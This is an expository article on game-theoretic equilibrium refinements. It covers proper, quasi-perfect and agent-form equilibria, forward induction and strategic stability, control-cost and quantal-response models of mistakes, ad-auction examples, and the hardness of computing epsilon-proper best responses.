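With ε at 0.01, X has a probability of about one in 100, Y one in 10,000 and W one in a million. The column player therefore chooses Y about a hundred times as often as W, although W is far better against A. The definition never compares Y and W directly. W is a mistake because going on to X is very slightly better, and Y is a mistake because X is much better. Since Y is more likely than W, the row player prefers C to B, which is consistent with the initial probabilities. The profile converges to (A, V).

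If the last decision is between W and Y instead, W and X swap roles, as do C and D. If W, X and Y are all available at one information set, quasi-perfection limits the probability of each inferior move to at most ε but does not restrict their relative probabilities. Hillas shows in this way that (A, V) is quasi-perfect in every tree, but the trembles that support it differ from tree to tree. The trembles in the table above would fail in a tree where the last decision is between W and Y, because Y would have to be rarer than W.

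### One sequence of trembles for every tree

The conjecture becomes true if the same trembles must work in every tree. Hillas proves that an equilibrium σ is proper if and only if there is one sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to σ and induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with the same table.

The proof above gives one direction because it turns the same ε-proper profiles into behavior strategies in every tree. For the other direction, Hillas constructs a tree that depends on the sequence. For each player, let S₀ contain the strategies whose probability stays positive in the limit. Let S₁ contain those whose probability stays positive in the limit given that the player doesn't choose from S₀, and so on until no strategies remain. In the tree, each player first decides whether to choose from S₀, then, if not, whether to choose from S₁, and so on, without learning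 anything about the others' choices.

At every stage the player almost always stops and chooses from the current group, because the later groups are infinitely less likely. Quasi-perfection allows this only if every strategy in the group is at least as good as every strategy in the later ones. Every strategy within a group keeps a positive probability, so all of them must be equally good. A strategy that is worse than another therefore belongs to a later group, and its probability relative to the better one goes to zero, as Myerson's rule requires.

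For the trembles that supported (Out, Right) in the game with High and Low, the groups are Out, then Low, then High. The construction gives the second tree, in which the row player chooses between Out and In and then between Low and High. The sequence of trembles fails in that tree because High is a better move than Low.

Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1997), in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium?*, reached a similar result by different methods. They state in the abstract that a profile is proper if and only if it is quasi-perfect in every tree with its table. Read literally, that is the conjecture that (A, V) refutes. Van Damme's account of their theorem includes the condition that the same sequence must work for all trees, which the counterexample shows is necessary.

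The converse is far from true for the weaker concept of sequential equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens, whose argument Hillas and Kohlberg repeat, add to any table one dummy player for each combination of plans, with no choices to make and a payoff of 1 if that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. Different combinations then always end at different points of a tree. So no player's move can prevent another player from moving, since the plans for the skipped part of the tree would make no difference to the ending. Play therefore always has a chance of reaching every information set, and every Nash equilibrium, however implausible, is sequential in every tree with the enlarged table.

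For quasi-proper equilibrium, the converse needs no condition on the sequence. Every table has a tree in which each player makes a single choice without observing anything, and in that tree quasi-proper and proper equilibrium are the same. An equilibrium is therefore proper if and only if it is quasi-proper in every tree with that table.

### Guarding against one's own mistakes

Selten's original definition for trees uses the **agent form** of the game, in which a separate agent plays each information set and has the same payoffs as the player who moves there. Each agent responds to the mistakes of all the others, including the same player's other agents.

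We can apply Myerson's rule to these agents instead of to complete plans. Ganzfried calls the result extensive-form proper equilibrium. To compare two moves at an information set, we hold everything else in the profile fixed, including the player's own imperfect behavior later on. The move with the lower expected payoff has at most ε times the probability of the other. The agent form is a finite table, so by Myerson's theorem such an equilibrium always exists.

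Ganzfried uses a small example to show how this version differs from the one for tables. Player 1 can choose Out, for a payoff of 1, or In. After In, Player 1 chooses between G, for a payoff of 1, and B, for a payoff of 0. Player 2 has no moves.

In the agent form, the second agent makes the mistake B with some positive probability q. Playing In therefore gives the first agent 1 − q, less than the 1 from Out, however small q is. The first agent must treat In as a mistake, so the only agent-form proper equilibrium is Out, with the second agent choosing G if play reaches that move.

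In the table, the plans (Out, G), (Out, B) and (In, G) all pay 1, and (In, B) pays 0. Properness requires only that (In, B) be much rarer than the other three. Probabilities proportional to ε, ε, 1 and ε², in that order, meet this requirement and converge to (In, G), so choosing In is proper. With ε at 0.01, player 1 goes in about 98% of the time and, after going in, chooses B about once in 10,000 times. Going in therefore pays 0.9999 on average, slightly less than Out. The agent-form rule would limit In to a hundredth of the probability of Out, but here In is about 50 times as likely as Out.

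In the table's version, player 1 compares the plan "In, then G" with Out, assuming the plan will be carried out as written, and the two tie. In the agent form, player 1 compares only the move In with Out, and the risk of a later B breaks the tie.

The same game shows why the theorem is about the play that trembles induce, not the limiting plan. (Out, B) is also a proper equilibrium of the table, with (Out, G) and (In, G) as mistakes of order ε and (In, B) of order ε². This plan includes the foolish move B, at a point that player 1 cannot reach after choosing Out. But among the plans that start with In, G is about 1/ε times as likely as B, so the induced behavior strategy chooses G in the limit.

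Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find it odd to choose In. They ask why player 1 would risk a later mistake, if mistakes are not completely impossible, when the best payoff is available at once. The answer depends on what a tremble means. If player 1 slips one time in a hundred, In is worth 0.99 and choosing it is an error. If trembles only express doubt about other players, In and Out are equally good, because this game has no other players.

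### The case against the agent version

A player who guards against their own mistakes may use a weakly dominated plan. In another of van Damme's games, player 1 can keep a decision or hand it to player 2. Whoever decides can choose well or badly, and a bad choice gives both players 0. A good choice gives player 1 a payoff of 1 whoever makes it, and gives player 2 a payoff of 2 if player 2 makes it and 1 otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by keeping the decision and choosing well. Handing it over gives player 1 at most 1, and 0 if player 2 errs, so it is weakly dominated.

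Yet handing over is part of an agent-form proper equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses badly with probability ε after keeping the decision, and player 2 chooses badly with probability ε². Handing over then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − ε², while keeping gives 1 − ε. The agent form doesn't limit how likely one agent's mistakes are relative to another's, so player 1 can trust player 2 more than player 1's own later self. In the table, player 1's proper choice is to keep the decision and choose well.

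In that game an agent-form proper equilibrium without dominated plans also exists, because player 2 may be the more careless of the two. *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) gives a game with no such equilibrium. Two players vote on which of them should make a decision, and both want it made correctly. If they vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider, who doesn't learn whether the vote or the coin picked them.

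Hillas and Kohlberg suggest payoffs of 10 each for the right decision. After a wrong one, the person who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1. If a player intends to decide correctly, voting for themselves makes no difference when the other player would also decide correctly, and reduces the risk of a wrong decision when the other might not. So voting for oneself and then deciding correctly is a dominant strategy for each player.

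In the agent form, both players have a positive chance of deciding wrongly, and we label them so that player 1 is at least as likely to do so as player 2. If player 2 votes for player 2, player 1's voting for player 2 makes a wrong decision no more likely than the coin toss would. Even if both are equally likely to err, this vote helps player 1 a little, because player 1 gets 1 instead of 0 when player 2 makes the error. If player 2 votes for player 1 by mistake, player 1's vote for player 2 automatically produces the right decision. So player 1 strictly prefers to vote for player 2, and every perfect equilibrium of the agent form therefore has at least one player using a dominated strategy.

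Hansen and Lund observe that ranking the agents' mistakes doesn't remove the problem, because every agent-form proper equilibrium is also perfect in the agent form. In the voting game, the proper equilibrium of the table is the one with dominant strategies, so the theorem would be false with agent-form perfection in place of quasi-perfection. Mertens argued for quasi-perfect equilibrium on these grounds, calling it "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

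The difficulty comes from requiring both players to agree about whose mistakes are more likely. For both to vote for themselves, each must consider their own future mistakes rarer than the other's. Blume and Meier's perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium allows this because players consider their own later mistakes, but each treats them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's. Such an equilibrium always exists, and it uses no strategy that is weakly dominated in either the table or the agent form.

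The one-player game and the game of handing over a decision separate the four concepts:

| | What player 1 compares | Out or In? | Keep the decision or hand it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper in the table | Complete plans | Either | Keep |
| Quasi-proper | Moves, each followed by the player's best continuation | Either | Keep |
| Proper in the agent form | Moves, with the player's own later mistakes included | Out | Either |
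| Perfect quasi-perfect | Moves, with the player's own mistakes far rarer than others' | Out | Keep |

These disagreements all depend on exact ties. All the concepts would select Out if its payoff were 1.01 and In if it were 0.99. More generally, Blume and Meier cite results showing that, in any given tree, the sequential, quasi-perfect and agent-form perfect equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs.

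## What does a proper equilibrium fail to rule out?

A proper equilibrium of a table leads to sensible play in every tree with that table, because players choose what is best given what can still happen. But players can also learn from what has already happened, and in some proper equilibria they ignore this information. Van Damme illustrates the problem with a game he adapts from one of Elon Kohlberg's.

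### An outside option

The game is a version of the battle of the sexes. Player 1 first chooses whether to stay home or go out. Staying home gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0. If player 1 goes out, player 2 knows it, and the two simultaneously choose between a concert, which player 1 prefers, and a football match, which player 2 prefers. They both get 0 if they end up in different places.

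| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Home** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

(Concert, Concert) is a strict equilibrium and therefore proper. (Home, Match) is also a Nash equilibrium, because if player 2 chooses Match, player 1 gets 2 by staying home and at most 1 by going out.

(Home, Match) is also proper. Let player 1 choose Home, Match and Concert with probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε², and let player 2 choose Match and Concert with probabilities proportional to 1 and ε. With ε at 0.01, player 1's payoffs are 2 from Home, 0.99 from Match and 0.03 from Concert, so each worse action is at most ε times as likely as a better one, as required. Player 2's choice matters only if player 1 goes out, in which case the match is 100 times as likely as the concert, so Match is better for player 2. The same holds for every smaller ε.

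Backward induction has nothing against this equilibrium either. Once player 1 has gone out, (Match, Match) is a strict equilibrium of what remains.

The objection comes from **forward induction**, the principle that players should, whenever they can, interpret an unexpected move as part of a sensible plan for the whole game. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to stay home and then learns that player 1 has gone out, giving up a sure payoff of 2. The concert might give player 1 a payoff of 3, but the match would give at most 1. Player 2 should therefore expect player 1 to be at the concert and should go there too. Player 1, foreseeing this, should go out.

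The two arguments differ in how player 2 explains the unexpected move. If going out was a slip, player 1 still expects player 2 to choose Match, and so will go to the match. If it was deliberate, it makes sense only if player 1 plans to go to the concert. Under forward induction, player 2 assumes the move was deliberate whenever it can be explained that way. But player 1 has to trust player 2 to reason this way, and gets 0 if player 2 doesn't. The forward induction argument also assumes that one person makes both of player 1's decisions. Van Damme points out that if separate agents made them, the decision to go out could not signal anything about the choice that follows, and staying home would be sensible.

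### Dominated strategies still matter

For player 1, Home strictly dominates Match. Without that row, Concert weakly dominates Match for player 2, and (Home, Match) is not perfect. So a strictly dominated strategy can still make a bad equilibrium proper, although Myerson's rule removed this effect in the entry game with Blunder. In that game, when the incumbent fights, the entrant does worse by blundering than by entering. Here, when player 2 chooses Match, player 1 does better with Match than with Concert, so Myerson's rule makes the dominated strategy the more likely mistake.

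It might seem best to delete dominated strategies first and look for a proper equilibrium afterwards. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, show that this can lead to an outcome that no proper equilibrium of the full game has:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 3 | ½, −1 | ½, 4 |

Left strictly dominates Center. Once Center is deleted, Middle weakly dominates Top and Bottom, and player 2's best response to Middle is Left. Only (Middle, Left) survives, regardless of the order of deletion.

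However, (Middle, Left) is not proper. Against Middle, Center gives player 2 a payoff of 0 and Right gives −1, so player 2 must choose Right much less often than Center. Top is then better than Middle for player 1, so player 1 cannot choose Middle with near certainty. In every proper equilibrium of this game, player 1 chooses Middle with a probability between 4/5 and 5/6, and player 2 gets between 2.17 and 2.2 instead of 2.

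Neither answer is obviously right. Deletion in rounds also ranks strategies implicitly. As Hillas and Kohlberg observe, it treats a strategy deleted in a later round as infinitely more likely than one deleted earlier, regardless of how much a player would lose by playing either one in the equilibrium under discussion.

### A lottery that changes the answer

We can add a row to the earlier battle of the sexes for a mixed strategy player 1 could already play, staying home with probability 3/4 and going to the concert with probability 1/4. Against Concert, this row gives ¾ · 2 + ¼ · 3 = 2.25 to player 1 and 0.25 to player 2. Against Match, it gives 1.5 to player 1 and 0 to player 2.

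| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Home** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Lottery** | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 0 |
| **Concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The new row is redundant, but (Home, Match) is no longer proper. Player 1 always does better with Lottery than with Match, so player 1 plays Match with at most ε times the probability of Lottery. If p is the probability of Lottery, player 2 gets at least p/4 from Concert and at most 3εp from Match. Concert is better once ε is below 1/12, so player 2 chooses Match with probability at most ε. Player 1 then does best by choosing Concert, and (Concert, Concert) is the only proper equilibrium.

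The lottery changes the answer because it sometimes sends player 1 to the concert but is a smaller mistake than going to the match. When player 1 expects player 2 to choose Match, going to the concert lowers player 1's payoff by 2, going to the match lowers it by 1, and choosing the lottery lowers it by only 0.5. Any lottery with a weight above one half on staying home has this effect. With a weight below one half, the lottery pays less than 1 when player 2 chooses Match, so player 1 can choose it less often than going to the match, and (Home, Match) remains proper.

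Van Damme draws the enlarged game as a tree in which player 1 first chooses whether to stay home or go on, and after going on chooses between Concert, Match and Lottery. Once player 1 has gone on, Lottery strictly dominates Match, so player 2 must choose Concert. Backward induction in this tree therefore gives the same answer as forward induction in the original one. The theorem about proper equilibria and trees doesn't guarantee that (Home, Match) survives backward induction in this tree, because the lottery isn't an exact copy of another plan.

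If advice to a player changes when we write down an option that the player had all along, the advice depends on a choice made by the person drawing the table. One could defend the difference by saying that the list of strategies describes which slips are possible, and that somebody holding a lottery ticket may slip in ways that others don't. But a table rarely contains reliable information of this kind.

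### Strategic stability

Kohlberg and Mertens took that view in 1986. They wanted a solution that exists for every game, doesn't change when we add or remove redundant strategies, avoids weakly dominated strategies, survives the deletion of strategies that no sensible player would use, and agrees with backward induction. No single profile can meet all these requirements in every game. Van Damme shows why by replacing the evening out with matching pennies:

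| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Home** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 should clearly stay home, but it is less clear what player 2 should plan to do. Under backward induction, player 2 shows each side half the time. If we delete player 1's Heads, which Home strictly dominates, player 2 should show heads. If we delete player 1's Tails instead, player 2 should show tails. If we add a lottery in which player 1 stays home with probability 1/4 and otherwise shows heads, player 2 shows heads with probability 2/7 under backward induction in the corresponding tree. Other lotteries give other probabilities, so the solution has to include all of them.

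Kohlberg and Mertens therefore defined a solution as a set of equilibria. A closed set of Nash equilibria is **stable** if every version of the game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property. In Wolitzky's game, no single equilibrium is stable on its own, but (Up, Left) and (Up, Right) together form a stable set.

In the battle of the sexes, suppose player 1's trembles lead to the concert more than three times as often as to the match. Player 1 never goes to the match on purpose, so player 2 does better with Concert, and player 1 should then go to the concert rather than stay home. No equilibrium in which player 1 stays home survives these trembles, and the only stable set contains only (Concert, Concert).

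However, a game by Faruk Gul shows that Kohlberg and Mertens's definition fails their own test of backward induction. Player 3 can take a payoff of 2, leaving the others with 0, or start a game in which all three players simultaneously name a or b. If players 1 and 2 name different letters, they get 1 each and player 3 gets 5. If all three name the same letter, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets 0. If players 1 and 2 name the same letter and player 3 names the other, players 1 and 2 get 0 and player 3 gets 1.

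In the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game, everyone names each letter half the time. This gives player 3 an expected payoff of 2.75, so player 3 should start the game rather than take the 2. Yet there is a stable set of two equilibria in which player 3 takes the 2. Players 1 and 2 both plan to name a in one equilibrium and b in the other. Whichever letter player 3 is more likely to name after starting the game by mistake, one of these two equilibria survives.

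Mertens later found a definition that meets every requirement on the list, but it uses algebraic topology, and checking it directly may mean examining every small perturbation of a game. Economists who apply stability usually avoid this check by using consequences of stability, such as forward induction, to eliminate all outcomes except one, and then relying on the theorem that a stable set exists.

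The same reasoning can also lead to a conclusion that is much harder to believe than the one about staying home. Suppose player 1 can't stay home but can throw away one unit of payoff in front of player 2 before they both choose where to go. Throwing it away and then going to the match pays at most 0, while player 1 can guarantee an average of 0.75 by keeping the unit and randomising. So if player 1 throws it away, player 2 should expect the concert, and player 1 can count on a payoff of 2. Keeping the unit and going to the match pays at most 1, so player 2 should also expect the concert if player 1 keeps it. Player 1 therefore gets 3 without throwing anything away, just because doing so was possible. Van Damme reports that this is the only stable outcome.

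Proper equilibrium still has a place in this theory, since van Damme's backward induction requirement is that every solution set must contain a proper equilibrium.

### Are costlier mistakes really so much rarer?

Greater care may also not make worse mistakes as rare as the ratio rule requires. One way to check is to let players choose how careful to be. Van Damme built such a model in the 1980s, and *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) develops a related one.

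In their model, a player chooses an intended strategy σ and a mistake probability ε. The strategy actually played is (1 − ε)σ + εη, where η is a fixed distribution over all the player's strategies. Lowering ε takes effort, which costs δ · v(ε), and v grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If l is the average payoff the player loses when η replaces σ, the best choice of ε satisfies

−v′(ε) = l/δ.

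With v(ε) = ε − ln ε, for example, ε = δ/(δ + l). When δ is 0.01, a mistake that loses 1 has probability 0.0099 and one that loses 7 has probability 0.0014. The ratio between these probabilities approaches 7 as δ approaches 0. Van Damme and Weibull prove that, for a broad class of control cost functions, all mistakes that lower the player's payoff have probabilities of the same order of magnitude in the limit. Control costs thus support Myerson's claim that worse mistakes are rarer, but not his claim that they are rarer by an order of magnitude.

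This model has a single level of care for each player, so it only compares mistakes by different players or in different situations. To compare one player's inferior strategies with each other, we can add δ ln p to the player's payoff for each strategy, where p is the probability of playing it. A mistake that lowers the original payoff by l then has a probability of about δ/(δ + l).

That is enough to reject (M, C) in Myerson's 3×3 game. Near (M, C), choosing R instead of C lowers the column player's payoff by about 7, so R has probability about δ/7. By symmetry, the row player chooses B with about the same probability. Choosing L instead of C lowers the column player's payoff by at most twice the probability of B, or about 2δ/7. Avoiding such a small loss is worth little effort, so the column player would choose L with probability at least 7/9, which contradicts the assumption that the column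 player almost always chooses C.

In other games, the same neglect of tiny losses has a less welcome effect:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Up weakly dominates Down, so (Up, Left) is the only perfect equilibrium and the only proper one. With control costs, player 2 rarely chooses Right, and player 1's expected loss from choosing Down shrinks as fast as the control cost of avoiding it. If each player's η is even and v is the function above, player 1 still chooses Down one third of the time in the limit. Van Damme and Weibull give one quarter, but their calculation omits a factor of one half from player 1's loss.

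They were mainly interested in what happens when people play a game repeatedly, adapt to recent play and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1 if both choose A, each gets 2 if both choose B, and both get nothing otherwise. Starting from (A, A), player 2 will switch to B if player 1 chooses B by mistake in more than a third of the recent rounds that player 2 looks at. Starting from (B, B), player 1 will switch to A if player 2 chooses A by mistake in more than two sevenths of the recent rounds that player 1 looks at. Leaving (B, B) therefore takes fewer mistakes, and if the probabilities of all mistakes have the same order of magnitude, play in the long run is nearly always at (A, A).

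But player 2 loses only 1 by making a mistake at (A, A), while any other mistake means a loss of at least 2. Van Damme and Weibull construct an unusual cost function that makes mistakes with a loss of 1 far more common than the rest. As the effort cost shrinks along a suitable sequence, play then concentrates on (B, B) instead. So the order of magnitude of mistakes can determine which equilibrium a model predicts.

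Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, treats mistakes as a permanent part of behavior. In its most common form, a strategy's probability is proportional to e^(u/δ), where u is its expected payoff given how the others actually play, mistakes included. A strategy that pays d less than another is e^(−d/δ) times as likely. With δ equal to 1, a gap of 2 makes the worse strategy about 0.14 times as likely, and a gap of 0.01 makes it about 0.99 times as likely, whereas the ratio rule treats the two gaps alike. *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) derives choice rules close to this form from van Damme and Weibull's approach.

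As δ goes to zero, any fixed gap makes the worse strategy infinitely rarer, as in Myerson's definition, but a gap that shrinks quickly may not. In the game above, Right becomes so rare that player 1 ends up choosing Up and Down equally often, so the limit of quantal response equilibria is neither perfect nor proper.

M equilibrium, a more recent concept due to Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis, keeps only the requirement that better strategies be more likely than worse ones, by however small a margin. Players' beliefs may be wrong as long as they rank the strategies correctly. It therefore predicts whole regions of behavior.

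Experiments suggest that the size of a loss matters a great deal. In 2001, Goeree and Holt tested the traveler's dilemma, in which two people each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the person who claimed more pays a penalty to the other. The only Nash equilibrium, and so the only proper one, is for both to claim 180, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180. About 80% of the subjects claimed 180 when the penalty was large, but about 80% claimed 300 when it was small. This is evidence against Nash equilibrium as a prediction when a player loses little by deviating, and no refinement of Nash equilibrium can account for the high claims.

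### Whose mistake is likelier?

The three-player insurance example showed that Myerson's rule never compares mistakes by different players. Milgrom and Mollner (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, show that this matters in the kind of auction search engines use to sell advertising. Advertisers get positions in order of their bids, highest first, and each pays the next bid below their own for every click.

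In their example, three bidders value a click at 3, 2 and 1, and the three positions bring 4, 2 and 1 clicks. Consider bids of 2, 1 and 0.5:

| Bidder | Clicks | Price per click | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bidder 2 would prefer bidder 1's position at bidder 1's price, which would give a payoff of 4 · (2 − 1) = 4. But outbidding bidder 1 would raise the price to 2 and leave bidder 2 with a payoff of 0, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

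It is also proper. Milgrom and Mollner choose trembles in which bidder 3 slips far more often than bidder 2, and bidder 2 far more often than bidder 1. Bidder 2 then needs to worry only about an unexpectedly high bid from bidder 3. At a price of p, bidder 2's payoff is 2(2 − p) in the second position and 2 in the third. The second position is better when p is below 1, so bidding exactly 1 is best.

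Any bid above 1 gives bidder 1 the same position at the same price, so bidder 1 could lower the bid to 1.1 without losing anything. Bidder 3 loses 1 by bidding above 1. Oddly, the supporting trembles make bidder 3's harmful mistake far more likely than bidder 1's harmless one. Myerson's definition allows this because it only compares mistakes by the same player.

The solution concept in Milgrom and Mollner's *Extended Proper Equilibrium* rules out this profile, because it requires trembles that don't lower the trembling player's payoff to be more likely than any player's trembles that do. Suppose bids move in steps of 0.1, and compare bidder 2's bid of 1 with a bid of 1.2. If bidder 1 drops to 1.1, the higher bid wins the top position and earns bidder 2 4 · 0.9 = 3.6 instead of 3, a gain of 0.6. If bidder 3 rises to 1.1, the higher bid keeps the second position and earns 1.8, while the lower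 bid falls to third and earns 2, so bidding higher loses 0.2. Bidder 1's change doesn't lower bidder 1's payoff, but bidder 3's change lowers bidder 3's, so bidder 1's must be more likely. Bidder 2 should therefore raise the bid, and the profile is not extended proper.

The article also describes extended proper equilibrium using a larger, symmetric game whose players come from a common pool. If all the players tremble in the same way, and their trembles meet the requirements of proper equilibrium, the resulting play in the original game is an extended proper equilibrium.

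Test-set equilibrium, the subject of Milgrom and Mollner's auction paper, is defined without sequences of trembles. The test set of a Nash equilibrium contains the equilibrium itself and every profile in which exactly one player switches to another best response. A test-set equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, either in the game as a whole or against the test set alone. In the auction, bidder 2 does better bidding 1.2 than 1 if bidder 1 switches to 1.1 or 1.2, and equally well against the rest of the test set. The profile is therefore not a test-set equilibrium.

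Milgrom and Mollner justify the test set by imagining that people review important decisions. Each player proposes a strategy, reviews it, and can replace it at a small cost. If a slip leads to another best response, correcting it isn't worthwhile, so one slip is enough to change what the player does. A slip to an inferior strategy survives only if the player slips again, either in the review or in choosing the replacement. If double slips are far rarer than single ones, the most likely departure from equilibrium by far is one player switching to another best response. This mechanism explains why mistakes that lower a player's payoff are rarer, which Myerson's definition assumes.

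The drawback is that some games have no test-set equilibrium. Milgrom and Mollner give an example with players Row, Column and Geo, in which (Up, Left, West) is the only Nash equilibrium. West gives Geo 0. East gives Geo 1 if Row plays Up and Column plays Center, −1 if Row plays Down and Column plays Right, and 0 otherwise. Down, Center, Right and East are all best responses to the equilibrium. The test set includes only profiles in which a single player switches to another best response. East is better for Geo if Column alone switches to Center, and worse only if Row and Column both switch, so East weakly dominates West against the test set.

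Every finite game has an extended proper equilibrium, so in this game it must be (Up, Left, West). To justify West, Geo must believe that Column's single switch to Center is no more likely than a simultaneous switch by Row and Column to Down and Right. Extended properness allows this belief because it doesn't restrict the relative probabilities of trembles that leave the deviating player's payoff unchanged.

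With two players, every proper equilibrium is both extended proper and a test-set equilibrium, so neither concept rules out (Home, Match) in the battle of the sexes.

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, compare trembles across players by treating them as deliberate experiments by people who are still learning how others behave. They use models of learning to derive which player has more reason to try a given strategy. Player-compatible equilibrium selects intuitive equilibria in several examples where neither perfect nor proper equilibrium narrows the choice.

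## How can an epsilon-proper best response be found when there are too many strategies to list?

If a player's strategies can be listed, sorting them from highest to lowest payoff and giving them weights 1, ε, ε² and so on produces an ε-proper best response. But in a game tree of ordinary size, the list is often too long for any computer to go through. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that works for any tree with perfect recall without listing the strategies.

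### Why the plans multiply

Suppose a player draws one of 52 cards, looks at it and says yes or no to an offer. The player has only 52 information sets with two moves at each, but 2⁵² complete plans, or about 4.5 quadrillion. A computer that examined a billion plans per second would need 52 days to go through them all, and with 80 cards it would need 38 million years.

If a player's own earlier move makes an information set unreachable, plans that differ only there always give the same result, so merging them shortens the list. Merging is harmless because these copies always tie and their number doesn't grow as ε shrinks. But von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, explains that merging doesn't help with parallel information sets, those that the player's own earlier moves don't tell apart. The information sets for the 52 cards are parallel because the deal decides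 which card the player sees. Every combination of answers is therefore a different plan, and each extra card doubles the list.

With the other players' strategies fixed, one answer to each card is at least as good as the other. We can call the better answer "no" and the other one "yes", swapping the labels where necessary. The expected loss from each yes is the loss from giving the worse answer to that card multiplied by the chance of drawing it. With two equally likely cards and losses of 2 and 4, the expected losses are 1 and 2. A plan's payoff is the best possible payoff minus the expected losses from all its yeses, so ranking the plans means ranking every possible sum of expected losses.

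### Only the average matters

A mixed strategy over 4.5 quadrillion plans would be too long to write down even if someone could compute it, but the players' payoffs don't depend on most of the information in it.

A player who will see one of two cards can randomise between yes and no in two ways. One is to toss a single coin and plan to say yes to both cards or no to both. The other is to toss a separate coin for each card. These are different mixed strategies, because the single coin never produces a plan to say yes to one card and no to the other. But only one card comes up, and either way the player says yes to it half the time, so no opponent could detect the difference and expected payoffs are the same.

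If we write a plan as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each yes, both mixed strategies have the average (½, ½). In general, the average lists the probability of a yes for each card, and payoffs depend only on these probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore look only for the average. They count a point x as an ε-proper best response if *some* full-support mixture of plans has x as its average and obeys the ratio rule. They don't have to write out the mixture, so the answer for 52 cards is a list of 52 numbers.

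A short answer need not be easy to find, however, and there are two obstacles.

### The sorted response is as hard as counting

Zhang and colleagues show that there is almost certainly no shortcut for computing the average of the sorted mixture without sorting the plans, because that average could be used to solve #Knapsack, a hard counting problem.

#Knapsack is the problem of counting the selections of items whose total weight is within a given capacity, where each item has a whole-number weight. With weights 2, 3 and 4 and a capacity of 5, there are five such selections: nothing, each item alone, and the items of weight 2 and 3 together. #Knapsack is complete for #P, the class of counting problems in which each solution is easy to check. A fast exact method for #Knapsack would therefore give a fast method for every problem in #P, including many for which nobody knows a fast way to find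 even one solution.

To turn the example into a best-response problem, let a player have one yes/no choice for each item, with the item's weight as its cost. Then add one more choice, whose cost is the capacity plus a half, in this case 5½. In order of cost, the plans begin:

| Yes to | Total cost | Weight in the sorted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | ε |
| 3 | 3 | ε² |
| 4 | 4 | ε³ |
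| 2 and 3 | 5 | ε⁴ |
| the extra choice | 5½ | ε⁵ |

The plans that come before the first yes to the extra choice are exactly the selections that fit in the knapsack. There are five of them, so the total weight on a yes to the extra choice is ε⁵ plus much smaller terms. Finding the exponent of that leading term therefore counts the selections that fit. The reduction works for any knapsack weights and capacity, so finding even one exponent in the sorted response is #P-hard.

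This result depends on #Knapsack cases with very large numbers, where the capacity may have as many digits as there are items. For smaller numbers, Jin, Park and Saha (2026) note in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* that a standard method counts exactly in a number of steps polynomial in the number of items and the capacity. They also give an algorithm for approximate counting whose running time grows roughly as the 2.4th power of the number of items. But an approximate count doesn't yield the sorted response, because an error of one in the exponent changes the weight by a factor of ε.

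### Some probabilities are too small to write down

The counting result concerns only the sorted mixture, and a player has many other ε-proper best responses. A different difficulty affects all of them.

Suppose ε is ½ and a player makes ten yes/no choices, where the costs of saying yes are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Each total cost from 0 to 1,023 belongs to exactly one plan, so there are no ties. The 512 plans without the most expensive item cost between 0 and 511, and the 512 plans with it cost at least 512. Each plan with that item is therefore worse than at least 512 others, all with different payoffs, so the ratio rule limits its probability to 2⁻⁵¹². Together, the 512 plans with the item have a probability of at most 2⁹ · 2⁻⁵¹² = 2⁻⁵⁰³, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵².

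The average must contain this number, because it is the probability of a yes to the most expensive choice. In binary, it begins with about 500 zeros after the point, which is still manageable. With 40 choices, the same argument gives about 550 billion zeros, so one entry of the answer would fill 69 gigabytes. In general, with d choices, the entry is at most 2ᵈ⁻¹ divided by 2 to the power 2ᵈ⁻¹. Such numbers are doubly exponentially small, meaning that their number of digits grows exponentially with d.

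Zhang and colleagues mention two ways to handle this. An algorithm can leave ε as a symbol and give its answer in powers of ε, since an exponent such as 2⁴⁰ takes only 41 binary digits to write. Or it can directly compute the limit as ε goes to zero, which is what the definition of proper equilibrium requires.

### Sorting the choices instead of the plans

For yes/no choices, their method sorts only the d costs. Number the choices from the cheapest to the most expensive and choose a small number ε̂ ("epsilon-hat"). The answer is

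x = (ε̂, ε̂², ε̂³, …, ε̂ᵈ),

so the player says yes to the cheapest choice with probability ε̂, to the next with probability ε̂², and so on. Sorting 52 costs takes a computer no noticeable time.

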